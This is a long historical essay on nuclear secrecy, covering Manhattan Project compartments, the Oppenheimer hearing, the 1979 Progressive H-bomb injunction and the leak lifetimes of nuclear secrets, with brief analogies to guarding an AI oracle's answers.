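Los Alamos benefited from its openness in 1944, when one group's measurements showed that the planned design for a plutonium bomb would not work. Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around another design that summer, and his division leaders already understood the problem and one another's work. But Soviet spies also worked there, and the open discussions gave them more to report.

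Simple arithmetic shows what Groves and Oppenheimer were trading off. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of betraying it in a given year, independently of the others. If 100 people know it, the chance of at least one betrayal that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. For 1,000 people it is about 63%. Dividing the 1,000 into ten compartments of 100, each holding a tenth of the secret, limits what each traitor can give away to that tenth and lowers the chance of losing any particular tenth to about 10%. The chance of at least one betrayal stays at about 63%, because there are still 1,000 possible traitors.

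The same reasoning applies to mistakes. If each reader has a 2% chance of spotting an error in a calculation, ten readers have about an 18% chance of catching it and 100 readers have about an 87% chance. Some errors show up only when somebody compares two facts. If those facts are in different compartments, nobody will notice the error, no matter how many careful people are in each compartment.

After the war, Leó Szilárd told members of Congress that compartments had caused a delay of about eighteen months in realising that the project could make enough enriched uranium for bombs. Szilárd had quarrelled with Groves throughout the war, and nobody can test his figure. Groves could also reply that every extra person who knows a secret might betray it, but a randomly chosen chemist is unlikely to correct a physicist's calculation. A sensible rule would admit the few people most likely to find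 a mistake, though officials can't always tell who they are. Whoever chose the readers of an oracle's dangerous answers would have the same difficulty.

Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, described a case in which telling people more seemed to help. The army had sent technically gifted recruits to run the laboratory's calculating machines without telling them what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them. By Feynman's account, they had solved three problems in the previous nine months and solved nine in the next three months. They began to work at night and invented better methods. They also started running several problems through the machines at once, so better motivation probably explains only part of the improvement.

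### Uranium at Oak Ridge

In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, Feynman tells a story about secrecy and safety at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos sent the physicist Emilio Segrè there, and he saw workers moving containers of uranium solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the enriched uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

The army officers in charge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required, and concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much in one place. But a much smaller amount can sustain a chain reaction when dissolved in water. The reaction wouldn't explode like a bomb, but its radiation could kill the people nearby. The physicists at Los Alamos knew this, but nobody had told the people who stored the uranium, because they were not supposed to know what it was for.

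Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He found large quantities of uranium stored close together, sometimes on opposite sides of a wall, where the people responsible for one room did not know what was in the next. He wanted to explain the physics to the plant's engineers. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the army refused, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how it worked. The colonel in charge agreed, and the engineers then redesigned their procedures and equipment.

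Feynman told the story decades later and enjoyed telling it, so he may have embellished the dialogue. But the danger was real. In June 1958 enriched uranium solution ran into a drum at one of the Oak Ridge plants and started a chain reaction, exposing eight workers to large doses of radiation. The plant's managers had access to the physics by then, so telling people about a hazard does not guarantee that they will avoid it.

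At Oak Ridge, Feynman needed to inform only the engineers and managers who decided how to store the uranium. Groves's own need-to-know rule should have included them, since they couldn't do their jobs safely without the physics, but the officials who applied the rule didn't know enough physics to realise this. The usual defence of wartime secrecy at Oak Ridge is that telling all of the plants' tens of thousands of employees about the bomb would have created a huge number of possible leaks. That is a good reason for not telling the operators at the dials, but not for keeping the physics from the engineers and managers. Need-to-know works only if the person who decides what others need already understands the work, including what could go wrong with it.

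The ignorance at Oak Ridge was accidental, but officials have also used secrecy to hide harm they knew about. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told its staff to classify documents on human experiments if releasing them might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Wellerstein's history, the law scholar Sudha Setty notes that officials have used the secrecy system to cover up inefficiency and malfunction, particularly where nuclear work did great harm to people and the environment. Compartments make this easier because the people who know about the harm are often the ones who caused it.

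### Policy without the facts

Officials at the top of government were also uninformed. Harry Truman was vice-president for almost three months but learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an essay that draws on the historian David Rosenberg, argues that secrecy and Truman's own reluctance to discuss nuclear weapons kept top officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission from knowing the size of the stockpile as it grew. Truman received his first formal count in April 1947, when the commissioners told him the number in person, having left it out of their written report. The country had only about a dozen bombs, none of them assembled, far fewer than many officials assumed.

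Hiding that number from Moscow made sense, because the Soviet government would have had less reason to fear the bombs if it had known how few there were. But this can't justify hiding it from the people who made American foreign and military policy. The essay argues that anyone the government can't trust with the facts needed for rational planning should not be a planner.

The essay traces a similar problem into the 1950s, when the stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons to 18,000. The Strategic Air Command, which would have delivered most of them, planned to use nearly all of them in a first strike. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, thought the command's strategy was flawed. The command did not share what it knew about Soviet forces, so it could dismiss the analysts' criticism as uninformed. Secrecy was only one cause of the build-up, alongside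 rivalry between the armed services and fear of the Soviet Union. The essay doesn't separate their effects, but it does show how a compartment can protect a bad plan from people competent to criticise it.

The essay accepts compartments. An open society was probably more exposed to spies than the Soviet Union was, and dividing information reduces the chance that any one spy obtains something decisive. But the essay objects to the way the government divided information by agency and armed service, which left several groups planning the same war without seeing one another's work. It proposes dividing information by smaller tasks instead and letting people with clearances argue freely within each task.

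Zaidi and Dafoe drew their warning about secrecy and deliberation from the debate over international control of nuclear technology. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The officials responsible for such a policy knew little of what they needed to know. In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, complained privately that the president and the secretary of state were making commitments on atomic energy without understanding the subject.

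Groves had secret surveys of the world's uranium. He believed that the Soviet Union lacked good ore and might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, which made a generous agreement seem less urgent. Many scientists expected it to take about five years, but few could see his evidence and challenge it. The Soviet test of August 1949 showed that he was badly wrong.

Better deliberation might not have produced an agreement. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who introduces the discussion of Wellerstein's book, thinks it very unlikely that the Soviet Union would have supported international control in the 1940s. Stalin distrusted the West, and his nuclear scientists were determined not to lose the race. Secrecy gave American leaders a false idea of how long they had to negotiate a treaty, but if Rindzevičiūtė is right, it did not prevent one.

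### The Oppenheimer hearing

Clearances also give the government power over its advisers, since an expert who loses his clearance can no longer take part in secret debates. After the war Oppenheimer chaired the Commission's main committee of scientific advisers, which in October 1949 advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman decided to go ahead, and Oppenheimer made powerful enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Commission in 1953.

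In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, whom officials had known about for years. Groves had ordered his clearance in 1943 despite security officers' doubts, because he considered Oppenheimer essential, and the Commission had cleared him again in 1947. One charge was instead that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

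A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Its members agreed that he was loyal and praised his discretion with secrets, but two of them voted against restoring his clearance, partly because they found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June the commissioners voted four to one against him. Henry Smyth, who had written the 1945 report on the bomb project, dissented. The majority denied that they were punishing Oppenheimer for his opinions and based their decision on his associations and what they called defects of character.

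The Commission did have some evidence against Oppenheimer. In 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviet Union, and he admitted it at the hearing. A system that depends on trust can't ignore such a lie. But if the Commission had only wanted to stop consulting him, it could have let his contract expire, which happened the day after the vote. It had also treated him unfairly. The FBI had tapped his conversations with his lawyers and passed information to Strauss. His lead counsel had no clearance, so he could not see secret documents that the Commission's lawyer used against Oppenheimer.

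The case is good evidence that officials can withdraw a clearance over a policy disagreement while giving other reasons. Other scientists learned from it that if they gave unwelcome advice, they could lose their access and with it any chance of correcting a mistake that only insiders could see.

In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, saying that the Commission had broken its own rules and conducted an unfair process. Current rules forbid officials to use clearances to retaliate against people who exercise their legal rights. Anyone who loses a clearance can appeal, normally to the agency that revoked it, and courts generally will not review the result.

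## What happened when the government tried to stop the H-bomb article?

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with an undergraduate degree in economics, tried to publish what he believed was the secret of the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He had no security clearance to revoke, so the government could stop him only by going to court. It won an order against the magazine in March but dropped the case in September, after a newspaper had printed much the same information.

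### How Morland put the article together

Morland (2005) has described how he did it. He wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1978 he was lecturing to opponents of nuclear power. He planned to build a model bomb that he could open in front of an audience, to show that the real bomb was an industrial product with parts from particular factories. To build the model, he needed to know what was inside a real one.

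Morland began by asking a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anybody knew the secret, and a student from Oak Ridge gave him a partly correct answer. He then compared two encyclopedia articles on the hydrogen bomb, one by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors, and the other by Ralph Lapp, who had published more on the subject than anybody else without learning the secret. Morland also talked to five prominent experts, but each either didn't know the secret or didn't want to help. One of them, George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to work it out, and none had succeeded.

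*The Progressive* gave Morland $500 for travel, and he took unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made parts for the bomb. He kept drawing designs and showing them to people who knew more than he did. In November 1978 he interviewed a Manhattan Project veteran at Los Alamos, whose casual remark about a published diagram gave him the idea he had been missing.

In its appeal brief, the government later argued that Morland must have had "significant guidance" from somebody with access to secrets, according to the *Washington Post* article *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979). Morland's own account gives this some support, since the veteran seems to have known more than the encyclopedias contained. But the Energy Department had permitted Morland's interviews with government scientists, and nobody showed that he had seen a secret document.

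### From the draft to the injunction

In February 1979 Morland learned that the magazine's managing editor, Sam Day, had sent the drawings to Rathjens, who had passed them to Washington. On 27 February the magazine delivered the article to the Energy Department, with a letter asking officials to check its technical accuracy. Judge Warren, who heard the case, describes what followed in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

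Two senior officials decided that a significant part of the article was Secret Restricted Data. On 2 March one of them met the editors and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could be published. *The H-Bomb Case* reports that President Carter wrote "Good move, proceed" on a memo about the affair. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish unless a court promptly stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency ban lasting until a court can hold a proper hearing.

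At that hearing, on 26 March, Warren first offered mediation by a panel of weapons scientists, media representatives and a lawyer. The news report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* says the editors refused to bargain over press freedom. Warren then issued a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. He ordered the magazine to account for every copy of the article and to keep its notes, sketches and tapes of restricted information in a safe place.

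The ban covered conversation as well as print. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, complained on the radio network MPR (1979) that he could not confirm or deny what other publications printed. Knoll and his fellow defendants, Day and Morland, had chosen not to seek clearances, so they could not read secret filings that their lawyers could.

### What each side argued

The government relied on the born-secret rule. While the case was pending, Goodale pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government therefore had to show only that the article contained Restricted Data and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act requires, not that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

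Government lawyers conceded some of the article's facts were already public, but insisted its core had never appeared in print. They also claimed a right to suppress public information if, once combined, it would do immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The secretaries of state and defence warned that the article would help hydrogen bombs spread.

The best-known scientist to support the government's case was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war. In a sworn written statement, Bethe said that the article described the essential design and operation of hydrogen bombs. He said he had not found these concepts in the public literature and did not believe that scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them.

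The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same information, that other countries already had it or could get it, and that the government could not censor the press in peacetime on the basis of a conjecture. In its May issue, it printed extracts from the affidavits under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*. In one, a board member of a nuclear fusion journal swore that someone with "an unexceptional knowledge of physics" could deduce the bomb's basic principles from widely available information.

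The two sides also disagreed about whether the public had any use for the details. Knoll wanted to show that secrecy did not make the country safe, and Morland thought citizens needed the information to form opinions on nuclear weapons. Warren saw no plausible reason why citizens needed technical details to debate policy. He was probably right about the general debate, but Morland also wanted to connect the bomb's parts to the companies that made them, and the details mattered for that. Morland later claimed that activists drove all those companies out of the business within a few years, though he gives no evidence that his article was the reason.

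The Federation of American Scientists urged an out-of-court settlement in a brief that greatly impressed Warren. The Federation expected similar disputes over other technologies. Genetic engineering, for example, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

### The Supreme Court's tests

American courts are more suspicious of prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, than of punishment afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The decision, which Princeton University's *Prior Restraint of Expression* reprints in edited form, allows exceptions. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that nobody would question a government's power in wartime to stop a newspaper from publishing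 when troopships sail or where troops are.

Forty years later the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In a joint opinion of only a few sentences, the majority held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" but did not explain what would meet it, so later judges have had to look for a test in the justices' separate opinions.

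Justices Black and Douglas thought the First Amendment left no room for orders blocking publication. Justice Brennan would accept one only if the government proved that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He refused to act on claims that harm "could" or "might" follow. He allowed, for the sake of argument, that the exception might extend in peacetime to information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, asked whether disclosure would surely result in "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. White added that Congress had not authorised such orders, and left open whether a suitable statute would change the answer.

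Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article differed from the Pentagon Papers. The Papers described events at least three years old, and he believed the government had shown little danger in publishing them beyond embarrassment. (White had been confident that they would do substantial damage.) Warren thought the most vital difference was that Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act, whose ban on communicating Restricted Data he read as covering publication in a magazine. He found the Act neither vague nor too broad. Since a nuclear war could begin without warning, he compared the article to a wartime report of troop movements. He concluded that the article also met Stewart's test, so he could have stopped it even without the Act.

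Warren's reasoning fits that test poorly. He wrote that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country to develop a hydrogen bomb faster. Such a country would still need a large industry, many scientists and years of work, and would then have to use the weapon or threaten to use it. That harm might be terrible, but it was neither immediate nor certain, and Brennan had rejected "could" as grounds for stopping publication. In his formal findings, Warren did call the damage direct and immediate, but only by treating a faster foreign weapons programme as the damage itself.

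### Can public facts add up to a secret?

Warren accepted that Morland had found some of his facts in public sources. But Morland also had to recognise which facts were relevant, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. Warren gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph. Warren also described a French team in the late 1930s that left an essential step out of its equation for a nuclear chain reaction. No physicist noticed the mistake for about a year, although the step later seemed elementary. A reader who is given the finished answer avoids losing time to such mistakes.

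Warren was right that a correct combination of facts can be much more valuable than the facts separately, but as a legal rule this is hard on writers. Every source a writer uses may be lawful, and only somebody who already knows the secret can confirm that he has combined them correctly, as the department did when *The Progressive* asked it.

Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory in California and the magazine's star witness, thought Warren also underestimated foreign governments. He debated this with Bethe in letters that were unknown to the public until 1999 and that Morland (2002) put online in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. A country cannot build a hydrogen bomb unless it can already build a fission bomb, so Kidder reasoned that any country in a position to benefit would have capable physicists who would search the literature systematically. He saw no chance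 that they would miss the relevant articles, or that they would fail to deduce the secret after reading them together.

Bethe thought the connection was easy to miss, partly because the most creative scientists do not usually read very much. He noted that France had excellent physicists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, but took ten years (actually eight) to get from its first fission bomb to its first thermonuclear test. Kidder answered that the delay might have had other causes and that the French had done their work before the most revealing articles appeared. Bethe also argued that Morland had visited sensitive sites that would never have admitted a South African or an Argentine.

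The correspondence ended with an undated note in which Bethe told Kidder, "On exhibits 3 and 5, you are right." The exhibits were a magazine article and an encyclopedia entry, and Kidder believes Bethe was conceding that the secret had been public for years. But Bethe may have been accepting only the specific correction that Kidder's previous letter had made about each exhibit, and he still disagreed with Kidder about France. Neither side submitted the letters to the court, so the judge never saw them.

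An oracle would be extremely good at combining public facts, the work Warren thought dangerous. If such a combination can be a secret, officials could not make an oracle safe by keeping classified documents out of its training. They would have to examine its answers, using reviewers who knew the secret well enough to recognise it.

### A mistake that nobody could correct

Warren knew of no earlier American injunction like this one, and he admitted that a mistaken ban would seriously infringe press freedom. But a ban could be lifted later, whereas mistakenly refusing to impose one "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this the "disparity of risk" and relied on it heavily.

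His reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that publication causes the catastrophe, *H* the harm of the catastrophe and *C* the harm of the ban. A judge who wants to minimise expected harm should ban the article if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the catastrophe is a million times worse than the ban, any *p* above one in a million is enough to justify the ban.

Special care over irreversible harm is reasonable, but with stakes this high the rule hardly limits the government, because officials can plausibly allege a one-in-a-million risk from a great many publications. Warren never estimated *p*. Only the risk that publication adds is relevant, and that may be close to zero if foreign scientists can find the same ideas in a library. A ban that fails to keep the secret does all the harm of censorship and prevents nothing. So the argument depends on whether the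 article contained anything a competent foreign team could not find for itself, which Bethe and Kidder disagreed about.

### How the case collapsed

The lawsuit prompted other people to search for information about the H-bomb. Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, searched public libraries and published his findings on 30 April and 1 May. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was helping the defence, found a weapon-test report on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library and mailed copies to newspapers. According to Knoll in The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the government admitted that it had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as revealing as Morland's article.

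The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. Both sides agreed that one of the library documents revealed all three ideas that the government called the essential secret. Warren still refused, in a second opinion on 15 June. He followed an earlier ruling that classified information enters the public domain only when the government discloses it officially, and held that an accidental release did not count. Librarians had removed the reports as soon as officials discovered the error. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as speculation, too vague to replace Morland's comprehensive account.

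Warren could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the documents, which had been on the open shelves for several years. If they had, the injunction protected very little. In effect, he required the magazine to prove that the information was no longer secret, although the Supreme Court puts the burden of proof on the government in prior restraint cases.

Four scientists at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, including Postol and Marsh, complained to Senator John Glenn that the government had itself released classified information during the lawsuit. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The appeals court scheduled a hearing for September, and in July the Supreme Court declined to order an earlier one.

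By then Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, was working on a letter. In August he sent it, 18 typed pages, to Senator Charles Percy, with copies to newspapers. About half the letter described how the bomb worked and how scientists had developed it. On Saturday 15 September the government obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing the letter. On Sunday the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in *The Progressive*'s home city of Madison, Wisconsin, published it. On Monday the government moved to drop both cases.

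The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) reported the official explanation for dropping the case. Justice Department spokesman Terrence Adamson said that Hansen's letter had exposed the three "critical concepts" the government was trying to protect, and that other countries could now obtain them more easily. Unnamed officials called the letter more accurate than Morland's article. Morland found obvious errors in the letter and was surprised that the government gave up. The journalist Gillette judged that the letter went far beyond earlier public accounts of the bomb's principles but contained few engineering details.

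Officials also suspected leaks. Babcock and O'Toole reported that the Energy Department had noticed similarities between the language in Hansen's letter and that in the government's secret briefs, some of which contained more sensitive material than Morland's article. The Justice Department opened a preliminary criminal inquiry but never charged anybody. Some of its lawyers thought a prosecution would be flawed because the government had admitted accidentally declassifying many of the same secrets.

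*The Progressive* printed Morland's article unaltered in its November issue. The case had already cost the magazine $150,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, and Knoll called the financial effect "catastrophic".

### What precedent remains

The appeals court never ruled on Warren's reasoning. Its entire decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979), dated 1 October, is the word "dismissed". Warren's opinion, which Middle Tennessee State University's account treats as a continuing precedent, is a weak one. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind any other court, though another judge may find it persuasive. Warren had also decided only that the government was likely to win, from affidavits and argument, before any trial.

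The case therefore left the main legal questions open:

1. whether the Constitution allows the born-secret rule to bind a private citizen who works from public sources;
2. whether a combination of public facts can be Restricted Data;
3. whether a statute makes it easier for the government to justify prior restraint, as White's opinion had left possible;
4. whether the government could have convicted the editors if they had published without asking.

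The government kept the article out of print for six months without a final ruling. A delay like that might be enough to stop a publisher with less money or less determined editors.

### What the lawsuit did to the secret

To get its injunction, the government had to tell a court that Morland was substantially right. One of its experts, Jack Rosengren, stated in an unclassified affidavit that the article described the basic design concepts and some specific features of American hydrogen bombs in relatively detailed form. Until then, a foreign reader could not easily tell Morland's diagram from the many wrong ones in print. Kidder thought Rosengren had exaggerated and that the diagram was more likely to mislead a bomb designer than to help him, in which case the affidavit made the article seem more reliable than it was.

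In the secret filings, the magazine's lawyer had listed the three ideas he thought the government objected to. The Energy Department's head of classification replied with a different list, which Morland later recognised as more accurate than his own. After the case ended, Morland read censored versions of these filings and used them to correct his article. The magazine printed a full page of corrections a month after the original article. The published text of Warren's June opinion also names the three ideas.

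The lawsuit had also helped Hansen. For one point in his letter, he cited a newspaper story about the report that the civil liberties researcher had found at Los Alamos. Without the injunction, the researcher would have had little reason to look for the report.

Bethe admitted to Kidder that the attention drawn by the government's attempt to stop the article gave other countries an incentive to consider hydrogen bombs, even if the article never appeared. But he asked what else the government should have done, since it could hardly let people publish major military secrets just to avoid drawing attention to them. Kidder agreed that the government should defend information that was both important and still secret. When it was unlikely to prove both, he thought it would do better to allow publication without comment.

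Silence works only if officials keep it routinely. If they sue over accurate articles and ignore the rest, the lawsuits show which articles are accurate, which is the problem with clumsy suppression that Bostrom described. But officials who declined to comment on any design, right or wrong, could not ask a court to stop the publication of one. To use the Act's injunction, the government therefore has to identify what it wants to hide, a drawback that Congress may not have considered.

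### Did publication help any state?

Nobody has produced public evidence that Morland's article or Hansen's letter led any country to build a hydrogen bomb, or to build one sooner. Five countries had the weapon in 1979. India claimed a thermonuclear test in 1998, which some experts doubt, and North Korea claimed one in 2017. Both countries had their own long-standing weapons programmes.

Bethe had worried most about South Africa and Argentina, and somewhat less about India and Brazil. South Africa built a few fission bombs and then dismantled them, and Argentina and Brazil never built any. This counts against his fear that an easy route to the hydrogen bomb would tempt such countries into making nuclear weapons, though they had political reasons to stop that were unrelated to what they could read. Kidder had expected those reasons to matter more, because a country needs a series of nuclear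 tests to develop a reliable hydrogen bomb and risks sanctions or even attack during them.

The evidence on how countries obtained simpler designs is better. The Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case* includes a speaker's account, from a conference on the case, of a fission bomb design that China gave to Pakistan in the early 1980s. The smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold the design to Libya. The speaker thought the network's uranium enrichment equipment was more important than the design, because making bomb material had taken 80 to 90% of the effort in the Manhattan Project. Libya had a tested design but no bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003.

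## How fast did nuclear secrets leak?

The secrecy lifetime of a piece of information is the time from its creation until an unauthorised party holds it. The best-documented nuclear secrets had lifetimes ranging from two or three months to about 35 years. The dates below are approximate because engineers finish a design gradually, and historians often know when a spy handed something over only from his confession or the recipient's files.

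| Secret | Created | Unauthorised holder | Route | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's finding that a uranium bomb was feasible | July 1941 | Soviet Union, autumn 1941 | A spy in the British government, probably John Cairncross | Two or three months |
| Studies for a uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge | 1943–44 | Soviet Union, February and March 1944 | Klaus Fuchs | Months |
| Design of the American plutonium bomb | Early 1945 | Soviet Union, June 1945 | Fuchs, with more from Theodore Hall and David Greenglass | About three months |
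| European centrifuges for enriching uranium | Early 1970s | Pakistan, by the end of 1975 | A. Q. Khan | Up to five years |
| The inside of Israel's weapons plant at Dimona | Mid-1960s | The *Sunday Times*, 1986 | Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician | About 20 years |
| Details of the W88, an American warhead | Mid-1980s | China, by 1988 | Unknown | Up to five years |
| The fission bomb design that China gave to Pakistan | 1966 | Libya, about 2002 | Khan's smuggling network | About 35 years |
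| Files of Iran's nuclear weapons programme | 1999–2003 | Israel, 2018 | A break-in at a Tehran warehouse | About 15 years |
| Reactor designs for American submarines | 1990s | A foreign government, 2020 | Jonathan Toebbe, a navy engineer | Perhaps 20 years |

### The spies at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory still ranks Klaus Fuchs as by far the most damaging of its wartime spies. Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain, was already spying when the British sent him to work on the American project. In early 1944 he was in New York, helping to develop a separation process for Oak Ridge. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Soviet reports of his meetings with his courier, Harry Gold. On 11 March Fuchs handed over fifty pages, but Gold said they lacked a general description and asked for a detailed plan of the whole plant. Fuchs did not like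 the request. He also reported that the Americans were withholding a great deal from the British.

Compartments therefore limited what the Soviet Union could learn from one man, but the Soviets had other sources. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of early nuclear spying and its possible lessons for protecting AI, lists several, including Russell McNutt, who supplied plant designs from Oak Ridge, and Alan Nunn May, who worked on the Canadian side of the project and provided a tiny sample of enriched uranium. In all, spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union.

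Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum, he joined the theoretical division and specialised in the method that the plutonium bomb used. The laboratory settled the bomb's main features around the end of February 1945. That June, according to Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs*, he met Gold on a bridge in Santa Fe and gave him an envelope containing the principal elements of the design. The Americans tested the bomb on 16 July, so the Soviet Union had the design several weeks before anyone knew it worked.

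Theodore Hall, a physicist, passed on the design independently of Fuchs. The leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if their first test failed, and a single report might have been an American trick. The second report made them confident enough to copy the design. They also badly needed a design that used plutonium, because Western governments had tried to corner the world's supply of good uranium ore. The poorer Soviet ore was better suited to making plutonium than to making enough enriched uranium for a simpler bomb. The leak therefore weakened the Western policy of controlling materials.

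David Greenglass, an army machinist, gave the Soviet Union less, but his material included a sample of part of the bomb's triggering mechanism. The fourth known spy, Oscar Seborer, was an army technician with training in electrical engineering. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified him from FBI files. A lawyer who had been the Seborers' intermediary with the Soviets wrote beside Oscar's name, "He handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb." The lawyer showed the paper to a friend, not knowing the friend was an FBI informant, and then burned it. Historians still don't know what Seborer passed on.

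Most of the spies acted from political conviction. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes the failure to catch them partly to the division of counterintelligence among several agencies, and partly to the project's need for talent, which kept it from being too selective. Hall, who volunteered to spy at 19, told the Soviets that they should keep up with the bomb's progress so that nobody could blackmail them at a peace conference. An employee of an oracle's owner might reason the same way if only one company or country had access to the oracle's answers. The study suggests that nationalism, money and a belief in open-source software could motivate people to steal AI secrets.

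### Khan and the later leaks

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got access to centrifuge technology through an ordinary job. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In 1974 the firm lent him to the plant at Almelo for about two weeks to translate papers on a new centrifuge, because he knew German and Dutch. A colleague became suspicious of him, and in 1975 the firm moved him to less sensitive work. That December he went to Pakistan and did not come back. He had obtained centrifuge designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts.

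In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Need-to-know rules did little to stop him, because his employer had given him a reason to read the papers.

The case of the W88, a US submarine missile warhead, is much less clear. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA a Chinese document, dated 1988, that contained secret details of the warhead. A US House committee concluded in 1999 that China had stolen these details. The intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained weapon secrets by espionage, but they could not establish how much it had or whether it had any blueprints. No court has convicted anyone of passing on the W88 information.

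Some of the other leaks did less damage than their place in the table suggests. American officials had believed since the 1960s that Israel was building bombs, so Vanunu's photographs mainly supplied details and proof. Toebbe mailed a sample of his submarine documents to a foreign government in April 2020 and offered to sell more, but that government gave the package to the FBI. The FBI then posed as a buyer and arrested him in October 2021.

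In these nine cases, the wartime secrets leaked within months, while most of the later ones stayed secret for years or decades. The cases don't show that governments have become better at keeping secrets. All three wartime leaks went to one country, which was looking hard for this information and had sympathisers with access to it. The later cases involve several countries and very different kinds of secret, and they are included here because they became famous.

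### Secrets that held

One nuclear secret lasted as long as it was needed. In 1940 scientists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have been significantly different if its scientists had seen the American figures. The Smyth Report revealed in August 1945 that American reactors used graphite, but by then Germany had surrendered. The secret lasted partly through luck, since the Germans could have discovered it themselves by measuring correctly.

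Nobody has found evidence that German or Japanese spies got inside the Manhattan Project. An ally obtained the bomb design within months, but the project apparently kept it from its enemies throughout the war, so how long a secret lasts also depends on who is looking for it.

In other cases, nobody knows whether a secret leaked. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler took a few secret pages about the hydrogen bomb onto a night train to Washington and lost them. Investigators never found the pages, which may have reached a spy or been thrown away.

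Any table of leaks is biased towards failures, because historians can write about a secret only after it has leaked or officials have released it. Suppose that, of 100 secrets, ten leak after two years each and 90 are still intact after 30 years. A historian who sees only the leaks will conclude that secrets last two years. But the 100 secrets lasted a combined 2,720 years (10 × 2 + 90 × 30) and only ten leaked, so each secret had about a 0.4% chance of leaking per year. At that rate, half of them would last more than 180 years.

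Some leaks are themselves secret, which creates a smaller bias in the other direction. Until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass. That year the American government released decoded Soviet cables that exposed a third, Hall. Russian intelligence had tried to protect him by inventing another spy, "Perseus". *Spies*, an old web page from the laboratory, lists Perseus as a possible fourth. The FBI had known about Seborer since 1955, but the public did not learn of him until 2019, so the count of four spies is a minimum.

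### The Seitz task force

In 1969 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a nine-member task force on secrecy, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz and including Edward Teller. Its report contains two different estimates of how long secrets last, though writers often cite it for the claim that they last between one and five years.

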